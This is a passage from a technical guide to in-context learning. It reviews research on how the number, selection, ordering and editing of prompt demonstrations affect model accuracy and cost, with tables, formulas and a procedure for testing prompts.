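This advice differs partly because it addresses different uses. Anthropic and Google mostly recommend examples for controlling format and phrasing, and Cheng and colleagues also found them useful for this. OpenAI advises caution with models that can already work out an answer. A company that wants correct answers should therefore start without examples, while one that wants a particular layout or tone has good reason to start with a few. Google's advice to always include examples is harder to defend as a general rule, because they badly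 hurt two of the five models that sorted news articles. The one Google model in that test did score slightly higher with examples, at every number tested.

### Up to 128 worked solutions

Many-shot prompting became known for its results on classification. Agarwal et al. (2024) and, soon afterwards, Bertsch et al. found that hundreds of demonstrations could make a model competitive with a fine-tuned one. Bertsch et al. also found that the order of the demonstrations mattered less as their number grew. Both findings encouraged the view that a user with a large context window could simply fill it with demonstrations.

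In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same holds for reasoning. They compared classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types, with the reasoning tasks GSM8K, MATH and DetectiveQA (questions about detective novels). Each reasoning demonstration contained a question, a chain of thought and an answer. A geometry demonstration was about 30 times as long as a bank query, so the team stopped at 128 demonstrations.

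More demonstrations steadily improved four ordinary models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on classification. On reasoning tasks, the same models' scores were unstable and often fell, even for Llama 3.3 70B. Four reasoning models (Qwen3 8B and 14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) generally improved in mathematics with more demonstrations.

The team later added OpenAI's gpt-5.2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the reasoning models, with the demonstrations in their original order.

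| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Geometry | gpt-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Number theory | gpt-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| DetectiveQA | gpt-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

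Qwen3-14B gained seven points on geometry between 16 and 128 demonstrations, and its chains of thought became 24% shorter. All of that gain came after 64 demonstrations, so a test that stopped there would have shown no benefit from adding more. The same model got worse on DetectiveQA, whereas GPT-5.2 gained five points on DetectiveQA and none on geometry. Several reasoning models do better at mathematics with more examples, but this does not reliably predict how a particular model will do on a particular task.

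Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn procedures from the demonstrations. To test this, they kept every question and answer but replaced all the chains of thought with the one from the first demonstration. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%, so the matching chains of thought helped a little. But Qwen3-8B still gained eight points between 16 and 128 demonstrations with the replaced chains, compared with nine with the matching ones. Most of its improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the additional questions and answers.

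The team also switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, which lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score with 128 demonstrations to 65.8%. They present this as evidence that the model needs to reason to use the demonstrations. But they compared the two modes only at 128 demonstrations, and reasoning might raise the score by as much with any prompt.

### Why the findings differ

Cheng and colleagues found that demonstrations did not help, while Chung and colleagues found that they sometimes did. But the strong models Cheng and colleagues tested were ordinary ones, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and Chung and colleagues also found that ordinary models did not reliably benefit from worked solutions.

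The disagreement about reasoning models arises partly because the studies start from different numbers of demonstrations. DeepSeek compared a few demonstrations with none. Chung and colleagues' tables start at 16, so they show whether 128 demonstrations are better than 16 but not whether either is better than none. A model's score could fall with the first few demonstrations and rise again with more. Llama 3.3 70B followed this pattern when sorting news articles, although it never returned to its score without demonstrations. If DeepSeek-R1 behaves the same way, DeepSeek's warning and Chung and colleagues' rising curve for that model are both correct.

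The range of demonstration counts tested also matters, because a test with only a few cannot rule out a gain from a hundred. Cheng and colleagues stopped at eight demonstrations, but Qwen3-14B showed no improvement in geometry until it had more than 64. The S-shaped curve in the previous section likewise starts flat before it rises.

None of these studies gave one reasoning model 0, 4, 16, 64 and 128 demonstrations on the same questions, an experiment that would settle much of this. Nor did any test the leading assistants of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Until someone runs that experiment, the safest assumption is that a reasoning model needs no worked solutions for ordinary mathematics, and that a large set is worth trying only when accuracy is still too low.

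### Similar questions can mislead

A common way to choose demonstrations is to retrieve those whose questions most resemble the user's. Software turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, then picks the demonstrations whose embeddings are nearest to that of the user's question. Chung and colleagues compared the most similar demonstrations with the least similar, averaging results over five models.

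Similar demonstrations clearly worked better for sorting bank queries, where similar-looking questions usually belong to the same type. In geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, similar demonstrations did worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set. This held for both ordinary and reasoning models.

One of the team's geometry problems was paired with a misleading demonstration. In the problem, a right-angled triangle has short sides of 60 and 80, a line from the right angle splits the longest side in two, and the task is to find the length of one piece. The retrieved demonstration also involved right-angled triangles and an unknown length. But its solution relied on 60-degree angles, which make one side exactly half of another, and the new problem has no such angles, so a model that copies the method gets the wrong answer.

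Demonstrations that a model had written itself generally worked better than the dataset's solutions, even when Chung and colleagues deliberately picked model-written solutions with wrong answers. With 128 demonstrations in number theory, Qwen3-14B averaged 94.4% with its own solutions and 91.2% with the dataset's. They suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily.

Qwen3-8B did better in number theory with 16 or 32 example solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B than with its own, but worse with 64 or 128. With 128, it scored 81.2% using Qwen3-14B's solutions and 88.5% using its own.

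### Putting worked solutions in a smooth order

Chung and colleagues measured order sensitivity by shuffling the same demonstrations into five random orders and calculating how much the scores varied. On classification tasks the variation was small, as earlier studies had found. On reasoning tasks it grew with the number of demonstrations, though not in every case. When the team repeated the test with new demonstrations, the standard deviation of Qwen3-8B's number theory scores rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.4 with 128, while Qwen3-14B's stayed between 0.3 and 0.9. Llama-3.1-8B's geometry scores were far less stable, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points.

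The team's explanation is that a model learns better when each demonstration leads gradually to the next, as in a textbook. To measure this, they turned each complete demonstration, including its reasoning, into an embedding. An ordered list then traces a path from point to point. If eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th demonstration, the step that leads to it is vᵢ = eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁, and the path turns at that point by the angle

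θᵢ = arccos[ (vᵢ · vᵢ₊₁) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ₊₁‖) ]

The angle is 0° if the path goes straight on, 90° if it makes a right-angle turn and 180° if it doubles back. The path's total curvature is the sum of these angles. Across random orders of 128 mathematics demonstrations, the correlation between curvature and accuracy was −0.55, so smoother orders tended to score higher.

Finding the smoothest order by checking every possibility is impractical, since even 16 demonstrations have about 21 trillion orders. The team's method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a good order instead. It gives a cost to placing demonstration j directly after demonstration i:

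D(i, j) = δᵢⱼ + γᵢⱼ

The first term, δᵢⱼ, is the distance between the two embeddings divided by the largest distance in the set. It discourages big jumps between topics. The second, γᵢⱼ, estimates how sharply the path would turn. To calculate it, the program finds the demonstration closest to the midpoint between i and j, then measures the angle between the step from i to j and the step from j to that demonstration.

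The program then searches for a short route through all the demonstrations, as in the travelling salesman problem. It builds a loop by moving to the nearest unvisited neighbour each time, improves the loop by reversing stretches of it, and cuts it at its longest step. It repeats this from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest result. For 128 demonstrations, the search takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

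The largest gain was 5.4 points, for gpt-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations, where accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.8%. Across the 24 reported combinations of task, model and number of demonstrations for gpt-5.2 and Qwen3-14B, the new order was better in 18, worse in five and equal in one, with an average gain of 1.6 points. A stricter comparison used a second order that also kept related demonstrations together but turned sharply between them. The new, smooth order beat it in all 16 cases, by between 0.2 and 7.7 points, so smoothness seems to help beyond the effect of keeping related demonstrations together.

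gpt-5.2 scored 81.2% on geometry with only 16 demonstrations in the smooth order, higher than its score with any larger number in either order. Rearranging a small set takes far fewer resources than making it eight times as long, so it is worth trying first.

### When more examples lower the score

Even on classification, where many-shot prompting has its best record, scores can peak and then fall as examples are added. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call this over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They asked seven models to separate software requirements that describe what a program should do from other requirements, such as speed or security. For each new requirement, they gave the models between 0 and 160 examples, choosing those that shared the most distinctive words with it.

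On the larger of the two datasets, performance generally peaked at about 5 to 20 examples. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B then declined gradually, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off. Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start, and Mistral-7B kept improving. When the models had to choose among 12 categories instead of two, the performance of the two Llama models and Gemma fell sharply as the number of examples grew. The GPT models showed no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples.

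The decline may have happened because the later examples were worse, since the program picked the closest matches first and each addition was less relevant than the ones before it. Tang and colleagues put more weight on the models' limited ability to handle long prompts. Llama-3.2-3B's output supports this explanation. After many examples, it began to assign several categories to a single requirement, which suggests that it was no longer following the task.

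They also found that the best number of examples fell when they updated the dataset's categories to match a newer industry standard. They suggest that the new categories were closer to what the models had learned in training. This agrees with the Bayesian account in the previous section, in which a model needs less evidence for something it already assigns a high probability. A company with unusual categories will probably need more examples than one that uses standard ones.

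### What 64 examples cost

If a company adds 64 examples of 150 tokens each to every prompt, it sends 9,600 extra tokens per request, or 9.6 billion over a million requests. The table shows what those tokens cost at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier ($8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million from the cache) with no caching, with 90% of requests reading the examples from the cache, and with all requests doing so.

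| Examples | Extra tokens per request | No caching | 90% cached | All cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | $4,800 | $588 | $120 |
| 16 | 2,400 | $19,200 | $2,352 | $480 |
| 64 | 9,600 | $76,800 | $9,408 | $1,920 |
| 128 | 19,200 | $153,600 | $18,816 | $3,840 |

These figures exclude any charge for storing the examples in the cache. Discounts also vary between companies. OpenAI's *Prompting* puts the saving at up to 75%, which would reduce $76,800 to as little as $19,200.

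Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how much the examples improve the results. If 64 examples raised accuracy by five percentage points, a million requests would produce 50,000 more correct answers. Each additional correct answer would cost about $1.54 without caching and about 4 cents with full caching.

Caching covers only the unchanged opening of a prompt, so the examples should come before the user's question. The details can vary by model. For example, from GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI places the contents of one instruction field after the user's input, and advises developers to put reusable material in an opening message instead. Choosing new examples for every question, as Tang and colleagues did, loses most of the caching discount. At these prices, 64 fixed examples read from the cache cost less than four freshly chosen ones.

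### Finding the right number

A company can find a suitable number of examples with a few hundred test questions and an afternoon's work. The following procedure is for tasks whose answers software or a person can mark as right or wrong, since tone and personality need different measurements.

1. Write a clear instruction and test it without examples. Read some of the replies marked wrong, because the fault may lie in the marking software.
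2. Set aside three separate groups of material: a pool of possible examples, questions for comparing prompts, and questions for a final check.
3. Test about four examples, then 16, then 64. In classification, include at least one example of every category. For a reasoning model on hard problems, try 128 as well if the budget allows, even if the results up to 64 are flat.
4. At each number, try several selections of examples and several orders. Record the average score and how much the scores vary.
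5. Choose the smallest number whose average is about as good as the best one, and test it once on the final questions. The winner of several noisy comparisons usually looks better than it is.
6. Repeat the test when the model changes.

Researchers can judge whether a difference in accuracy between two prompts is real by testing both on the same n questions. If b is the number of questions that only the first prompt gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. When this difference is small, its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n. The true difference will usually lie within two standard errors of the measured one.

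Cheng and colleagues' counts for Llama-3.1-8B show that even a large test can be imprecise. Of 1,319 problems, the model solved 91 only without examples and 92 only with eight examples. The measured difference is 1/1,319, or less than 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of √183/1,319, or about one point. The examples could therefore have raised or lowered the model's true accuracy by as much as two points. With 200 questions and the same rate of disagreement between the prompts, the margin would be about five points either way, larger than most gains from adding examples to a strong model.

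## Which examples to give

A company that has decided to use three examples still has to choose which ones. It can draw them at random, take those most like the user's question, spread them across different kinds of question, or test which ones improve the results. None of these methods is best for every task, and they differ in how much data and testing they need.

### Random choice and nearest neighbours

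Random selection requires only a few labelled examples and no extra computation. Every request can use the same examples, which preserves the caching discount. Random selection also suits long prompts, because a model becomes less sensitive to the choice of examples when it has many, according to the survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026).

Nearest-neighbour retrieval, introduced in the previous section, needs a pool of labelled examples, often hundreds or thousands. Writing E(x) for the embedding of a text x, the program ranks the pool by cosine similarity to the user's question, x_q:

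similarity(x, x_q) = E(x) · E(x_q) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(x_q)‖)

The result is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

This rule works best when similar inputs have the same answer. In *You Only Edit Once*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B sort bank queries into 77 types, with one example before each query. The model got 5% right with a random example and 91% with the nearest one. The nearest example usually has the correct label, so the model may only have to copy it. A random example nearly always has the wrong label for the query, and the 5% score suggests that the rest of the prompt gave the model little information about the other 76 types. Similarity is a much worse guide for reasoning problems, where a similar-looking example can suggest the wrong method, as the previous section described.

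### Three near-duplicates and a diverse set

Similarity can also mislead when the aim is to steer behaviour, because embeddings mostly reflect what a question is about, not how the assistant should answer it. Suppose the company with the blunt assistant adds two demonstrations to its original three, one judging the opening of a short story and the other the opening of a memoir. The desired output in both begins with "No". A user then asks, "I've written a poem for my sister's wedding. Will she like it?" The assistant should say that it can't know.

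The three nearest examples are those about the novel, the short story and the memoir. In all three, the assistant rejects a piece of writing and never admits ignorance. A model that follows them closely might tell the user that the sister will hate the poem.

Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, tested a rule that avoids such repetition. The program takes the nearest example first. It then adds one example at a time, choosing the one with the highest score, where S is the set chosen so far:

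score(x) = α · similarity(x, x_q) + (1 − α) · [1 − average similarity of x to the examples in S]

Here α sets the balance between similarity and diversity, and Xiao and colleagues used ½. The next table applies the rule to the poem question, using invented similarities. The calculation also uses assumed similarities of 0.30 between the landlord example and each writing example, 0.20 between the landlord and rice examples, and 0.10 between the rice example and each writing example.

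| Example | Similarity to the poem question | Similarity to the novel | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.70 | – | chosen first | – |
| Short story | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.365 | 0.528 |
| Memoir | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.355 | 0.518 |
| Landlord | 0.50 | 0.30 | **0.600** | – |
| Rice | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.575 | **0.550** |

The program selects the company's original three demonstrations: a blunt verdict, an admission of ignorance and a plain answer. The third choice is close. If α were 0.6, the short-story example would replace the rice example. With a pool this small, the company would do better to list the behaviours it wants and pick an example of each by hand.

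### Where diversity helps

Xiao and colleagues compared this mixed rule with random choice, with nearest neighbours, and with a rule that shortlists 100 very different examples and then takes the nearest from that list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B with four examples. They used the instruction-trained version of the model for mathematics and the base version for everything else.

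| Task | Random | Nearest | Nearest from a diverse shortlist | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 91.3 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| GeoQuery (turning questions into database queries) | 12.5 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 71.1 |

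The team concludes that diversity helps more on harder tasks, but the table supports this only partly. The mixed rule beat nearest neighbours by eight points on GeoQuery. It gained nothing on mathematics or reading, where random examples did at least as well as any others.

A better explanation for the pattern is what the model has to learn from the examples. On SQuAD, an answer counts only if it matches the answer key exactly, and a single random example raised accuracy from 42% to 69%. The model could already read the passages and only had to learn the expected form of an answer, which almost any example could show. On GeoQuery, it had to learn how to write the queries, which required examples that were both relevant and varied. Diversity also helped when the examples came from a different source than the questions. When the team used shopping reviews as examples for judging film reviews,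 the mixed rule beat nearest neighbours.

Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *KITE*, discount repetition in a more refined way. After each choice, their program recalculates every remaining similarity to remove whatever the chosen examples already account for. Write k(x, z) for the original similarity of example x to the user's question z. After one example, s, the adjusted similarity is

k_s(x, z) = k(x, z) − k(x, s) · k(s, z) / [k(s, s) + β]

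where β is a small constant, 0.02 in their experiments. In the poem case, choosing the novel cuts the short story's similarity from 0.68 to 0.03, but the landlord's only from 0.50 to 0.29. The program then picks the example with the highest value of

k_S(x, z)² / [β + k_S(x, x)] + λ · log[β + k_S(x, x)]

The first term rewards relevance that the chosen set S does not yet supply, the second rewards novelty, and λ sets the balance.

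Singh and colleagues tested KITE on stronger models than most such studies use, with five examples per prompt and seven classification tasks. Choosing examples with KITE instead of nearest neighbours raised average accuracy from 81.2% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1, from 81.6% to 82.9% for GPT-5.2 and from 82.3% to 83.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Even these small gains may be overstated, because the team reported each method's best result over five ways of calculating similarity, and that choice affects KITE but hardly affects nearest neighbours.

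### Choosing by measured effect

A company can also find out which examples work by testing them. For this it needs a pool of examples, a separate set of held-out questions with a way to score the replies, and the budget for many trial runs. The program tests many random sets of examples and calculates each example's influence:

influence(i) = average accuracy of the sets with i − average accuracy of the sets without i

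*Process In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the method this way. If sets that include the landlord example average 82% and sets without it average 79%, its influence is three percentage points. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) also tried a linear formula, fitted to the same trials, in which each example raises or lowers the predicted accuracy by a fixed amount.

Testing 200 sets of examples on 100 questions each takes 20,000 replies, but the company does this only once. It then uses the chosen examples in every request, so it keeps the caching discount that it would lose by retrieving different examples each time. This makes measured influence an attractive way to choose examples for steering a behaviour, provided that someone can score the held-out replies for that behaviour.

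A cheaper test removes one example at a time from a finished prompt, but it can give a false picture when examples overlap. Suppose an instruction alone scores 60%, adding either of two near-duplicates raises the score to 70%, and adding both also gives 70%. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look worthless, although removing the pair costs ten points. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this error. It adds the examples in every possible order and averages what each one contributes at the moment it joins:

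φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_π [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of examples, π runs over all orders, P is the set of examples before i in that order, and v is accuracy. Each near-duplicate adds ten points when it comes before the other and none when it comes after it, so its value is five.

*PIAST* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2025) used Qwen2.5-7B to compare Shapley values, estimated from a random sample of example orders, with removing one example at a time. The two methods did about equally well on several classification tasks. But on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, accuracy was 75.9% with Shapley values and 69.7% with removal.

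Another approach is to train small models, called judges, to predict whether a set of examples will work. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains judges on records of how often random sets lead to a correct answer for each training question. For a new question, the method draws random sets until a judge accepts one or the budget runs out. On five classification datasets with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, it had the best average accuracy, up to 3.4% above other trained selectors, and ran up to 23 times faster.

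### A correct example can do harm

Most people who write demonstrations check that each one is right. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, show that this is not enough. They distinguish an example's correctness from its utility. Let g be the rule that gives the right output for any input. An example (xᵢ, yᵢ) is correct if

yᵢ = g(xᵢ)

Correctness therefore depends only on the example itself. Utility depends on the other examples in the prompt, D, and on the questions that users will ask, Q. Let R_Q(D) be the risk, which is the model's expected error rate on those questions. The utility of example i is the change in risk when someone removes it:

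utility(i) = R_Q(D without i) − R_Q(D)

An example that raises the error rate from 10% to 12% has a utility of −2 percentage points, so it is harmful even if it is correct.

To test this, Qiu and colleagues changed the inputs of correct examples while keeping the examples correct. In film reviews, they reversed the sentiment and updated the label. For instance, they changed "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed the label from positive to negative. In logic problems, they added irrelevant facts and shuffled the premises without changing the reasoning or the answer. In mathematics problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of the marbles in a problem about counting them.

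The main experiment used SST-2, the film-review dataset, with 32 examples in each prompt. The team replaced none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the examples with edited versions, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Every example and question came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis and output only "positive" or "negative". The test questions were unedited reviews. The table gives accuracy for eight of the 15 models.

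| Model | No examples | 32 original | Half edited | Three-quarters edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 |
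| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

With all 32 examples edited, 12 of the 15 models did worse than with no examples, five of them by less than one point. Llama-2-7B fell 39.5 points below its zero-shot score and Llama-3.1-8B fell 32.2. Both were already slightly below zero-shot with half the examples edited. The largest model in each family usually lost the least, and the newest large ones barely changed. The zero-shot scores suggest a test set of only about 110 sentences, so differences of a point or less mean little.

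Confusion about the task doesn't explain the largest drops. When the team replaced the inputs with facts that express no sentiment, such as "The sun rises in the east", Llama-2-7B still scored 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 95.1%. These sentences lowered both models' scores less than correctly labelled reviews did.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a prompt full of negated sentences teaches the model to expect reversals, even in ordinary reviews. The effect resembles that of the flipped-label experiments described earlier. If the model gives too little weight to "can't", the prompt becomes a series of examples that pair "wonderful" with the label "negative".

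The reverse experiment supports this account. When the test reviews were edited too, the original examples became the harmful ones. Llama-2-7B scored 93.6% on the edited reviews with no examples, 48.0% with 32 original examples and 88.7% with 32 edited ones. Of the 15 models, 11 did better on edited reviews with edited examples than with original ones. But three did worse, including Gemma-4 2B, which fell from 46.1% to 28.8%, so matching the examples to the questions doesn't always help.

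The harm also built up unevenly. For Llama-2-7B, editing the first eight examples lowered the score by 1.5 points, or about 0.2 points each, while editing the last eight lowered it by 23.4 points, or about 2.9 each. Qiu and colleagues' mathematics helps to show why testing examples one at a time can miss this harm. Let m be the share of the model's attention, in a loose sense, that goes to edited examples, and w the share that goes to one of them. Removing that example changes m to (m − w)/(1 − w). If 16 of 32 examples are edited and all 32 count equally, removing one edited example lowers m only from 50% to 48.4%. Its measured utility will then be close to zero, even if the 16 together do serious harm.

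The effects on logic and mathematics were mostly smaller. On the hardest logic problems, with eight examples per prompt, editing all the examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. On the complex mathematics problems, with 16 examples, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, but Llama-2-13B's did not fall.

The blunt assistant could have the same problem. Every demonstration of candour might be a justified "No" to bad writing. A reviewer who checked them one by one would approve them all, but together they suggest that the assistant should reject whatever a writer submits. At least one demonstration should therefore plainly approve good work.

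### Editing and rewriting examples

The quality of examples chosen from a pool depends on what the pool contains and how well the selection method searches it. Newer methods improve an initial selection or have a model write the examples.

Wen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to make at most one change to a set of nearest-neighbour examples. It can keep the set, delete one example or swap one for another from the pool, but it doesn't change the text of the examples. In training, it earned a reward whenever Llama-3-8B answered correctly with the resulting set. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, which was not used in that training. It lists the number of examples each method started with, so an edited set may contain one fewer.

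| Task | Examples | Random | Nearest | Nearest, after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (type of question) | 1 | 27.4 | 72.0 | 87.8 |
| TREC | 4 | 56.5 | 89.4 | 92.4 |
| DBPedia (topic) | 1 | 25.7 | 90.3 | 96.3 |
| DBPedia | 4 | 41.0 | 96.6 | 97.8 |

Most of the gain over choosing examples at random comes from retrieval, and the edit adds most when there is only one example. Better edits are possible, because using the correct answers to find the best single edit for each TREC question raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with four examples by 16.8 points, compared with 7.4 for the trained editor. On two mathematics datasets, the editor made almost no difference to scores on GSM8K and slightly lowered them on AQuA-RAT.

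Batorski and Swoboda's PIAST writes new examples, starting with a varied set that a model drafts from a human-written instruction. The program then estimates each example's Shapley value on a sample of labelled questions, finds the least useful example, and tests whether to keep it, drop it or replace it with a newly written one. It repeats this many times with fresh samples, mixing in some earlier questions so that the examples don't fit only the latest sample.

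With the instruction alone, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 75.6% on seven classification tasks. Adding a model's first drafts of examples raised the average to 78.0%, the improvement loop raised it to 81.5%, and a longer run raised it to 82.8%. On Subj, the first drafts added less than two points to the instruction's 58.0%, while the loop added another 16 points. A model's first attempt at writing examples therefore still needs testing.

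More testing can also fit the examples too closely to one model. When Batorski and Swoboda moved the Subj prompts from Qwen to Mistral-7B, those from the longer run scored 68.8%, compared with 72.9% for those from the normal run.

Their main comparison does not include randomly drawn human examples, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from rewriting and how much from testing. Chung and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, are better evidence that the wording matters, since models often did better with solutions they had written themselves than with those in the dataset.

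*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) replaces many examples in the prompt with a short summary of what they teach. On difficult reasoning tasks, the summary performed as well as or better than the full set of examples, with far fewer tokens. It also matched retrieval without searching a pool of examples for every question.

### Searching over examples and instructions together

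Prompt optimisers automate the whole process by trying many prompts, scoring each on labelled questions and keeping the best. MIPROv2, part of the DSPy programming framework, searches for the instruction and the examples together. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) explains that MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation, in which the scores of earlier combinations guide the choice of the next one to test.

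*Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction* (2026) describes a typical set-up. For each of two steps in a program, MIPROv2 had six versions of the instruction and could include at most two examples. The examples came from the model's own replies to training questions, and only replies that passed a check were eligible.

Researchers disagree about whether examples or instructions matter more. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024) compared optimising each on difficult tasks, using Google's PaLM 2 models and roughly equal computing budgets. In the great majority of cases, optimising only the examples beat the best method of optimising only the instructions. Batorski and Swoboda also find that examples matter more. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, their method, PIAST, scored 91.7%, while the best method that only rewrote instructions scored 83.4%. On classification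 the lead was much smaller, at 81.5% to 81.1%. Some of the GSM8K gain may come from clearer answer formatting, which accounted for the apparent benefit of examples in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *GEPA*. Their optimiser changes only the instruction. A model reads a few of the program's attempts and comments on what went wrong, which are supplied with them, then proposes a revision. GEPA keeps the revision for further testing if it scores better on the same questions. On GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every benchmark, with an overall gain of 13% compared with MIPROv2's 5.6%.

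The comparison between GEPA and MIPROv2 doesn't isolate the effect of instructions versus examples, because GEPA also uses written feedback, while MIPROv2 relies on scores. GEPA's instructions can also contain examples. One prompt that GEPA generated for a search task included a worked case about a small parish, with the query to use, "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The newer models may also be better at following long instructions than PaLM 2 was. For a current assistant, a company should therefore let the search change both the instructions and the examples.

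The score that guides the search matters as much as the search method. Batorski and Swoboda warn that their examples may not help if the score doesn't reflect what the user wants. An optimiser that scored the blunt assistant only on avoiding praise could choose three examples that all begin with "No".

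## How order, format and label bias change the result

Two prompts with the same instruction and examples can produce different answers if they order or format the examples differently. In early models, this could determine whether a prompt worked at all. The effect is smaller in most newer models, and some of it came from how researchers scored the answers, but it can still mislead someone who tests a prompt only once.

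### What the surveys conclude

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, surveyed research on how demonstrations affect in-context learning. They conclude that models of every size are sensitive to the choice and order of examples, and that the size of both effects depends on the model and the data. Reordering can't always make up for poorly chosen examples. In one study they cite, which used four examples to sort questions by type, even the best of the 24 possible orders did worse than a random baseline for nine of 30 sets of examples. The survey found conflicting evidence on how many examples to give and on how much correct labels matter.

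Their survey leaves out prompt templates. A broader review, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), concludes that sensitivity to prompts has changed form but not disappeared. Later models depend less on carefully written examples, but may react to changes in wording, requested output format or available tools. Among older surveys, *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) covers early techniques, and *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) argues that researchers paid too little attention to the effects of randomness.

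### Four examples in 24 orders

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) arranged four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders and tested each order on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave an accuracy of over 85%, while others did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found an even wider range, from 54.3% to 93.4%, for a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights.

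Good example orders did not carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Across all 24 orders, the correlation between the scores of the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05. Larger models' scores varied less with order on film reviews but still varied on Subj, the subjectivity test.

Most of the bad orders had the same fault, which was that the model gave nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to find good orders without any additional labelled data. The model first writes some new inputs in the style of the examples. For each order, the program then has the model label these inputs and calculates the entropy of the labels, where p_v is the share of inputs that receive label v:

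entropy = −Σ_v p_v · log p_v

An order of examples that produces half positive and half negative labels has an entropy of 0.69, while one that produces 95% positive labels has an entropy of 0.20. The program keeps the orders with the highest entropy. For the largest GPT-2, this raised average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method favours even predictions, so it could pick poor orders for a task in which one answer really is much more common than the others.

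### Comparing order with selection

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether the order of examples matters as much as the choice of examples. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and tested each set in ten orders on the same 500 questions. To apply the same order to different sets, they sorted each set alphabetically, by label and then by text, before shuffling all the sets in the same way.

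Let aᵢⱼ be the accuracy with set i in order j, M the number of sets and P the number of orders. The two measures are averages of standard deviations (SD):

order sensitivity = (1/M) · Σᵢ SD(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ_P)

selection sensitivity = (1/P) · Σⱼ SD(a₁ⱼ, …, a_Mⱼ)

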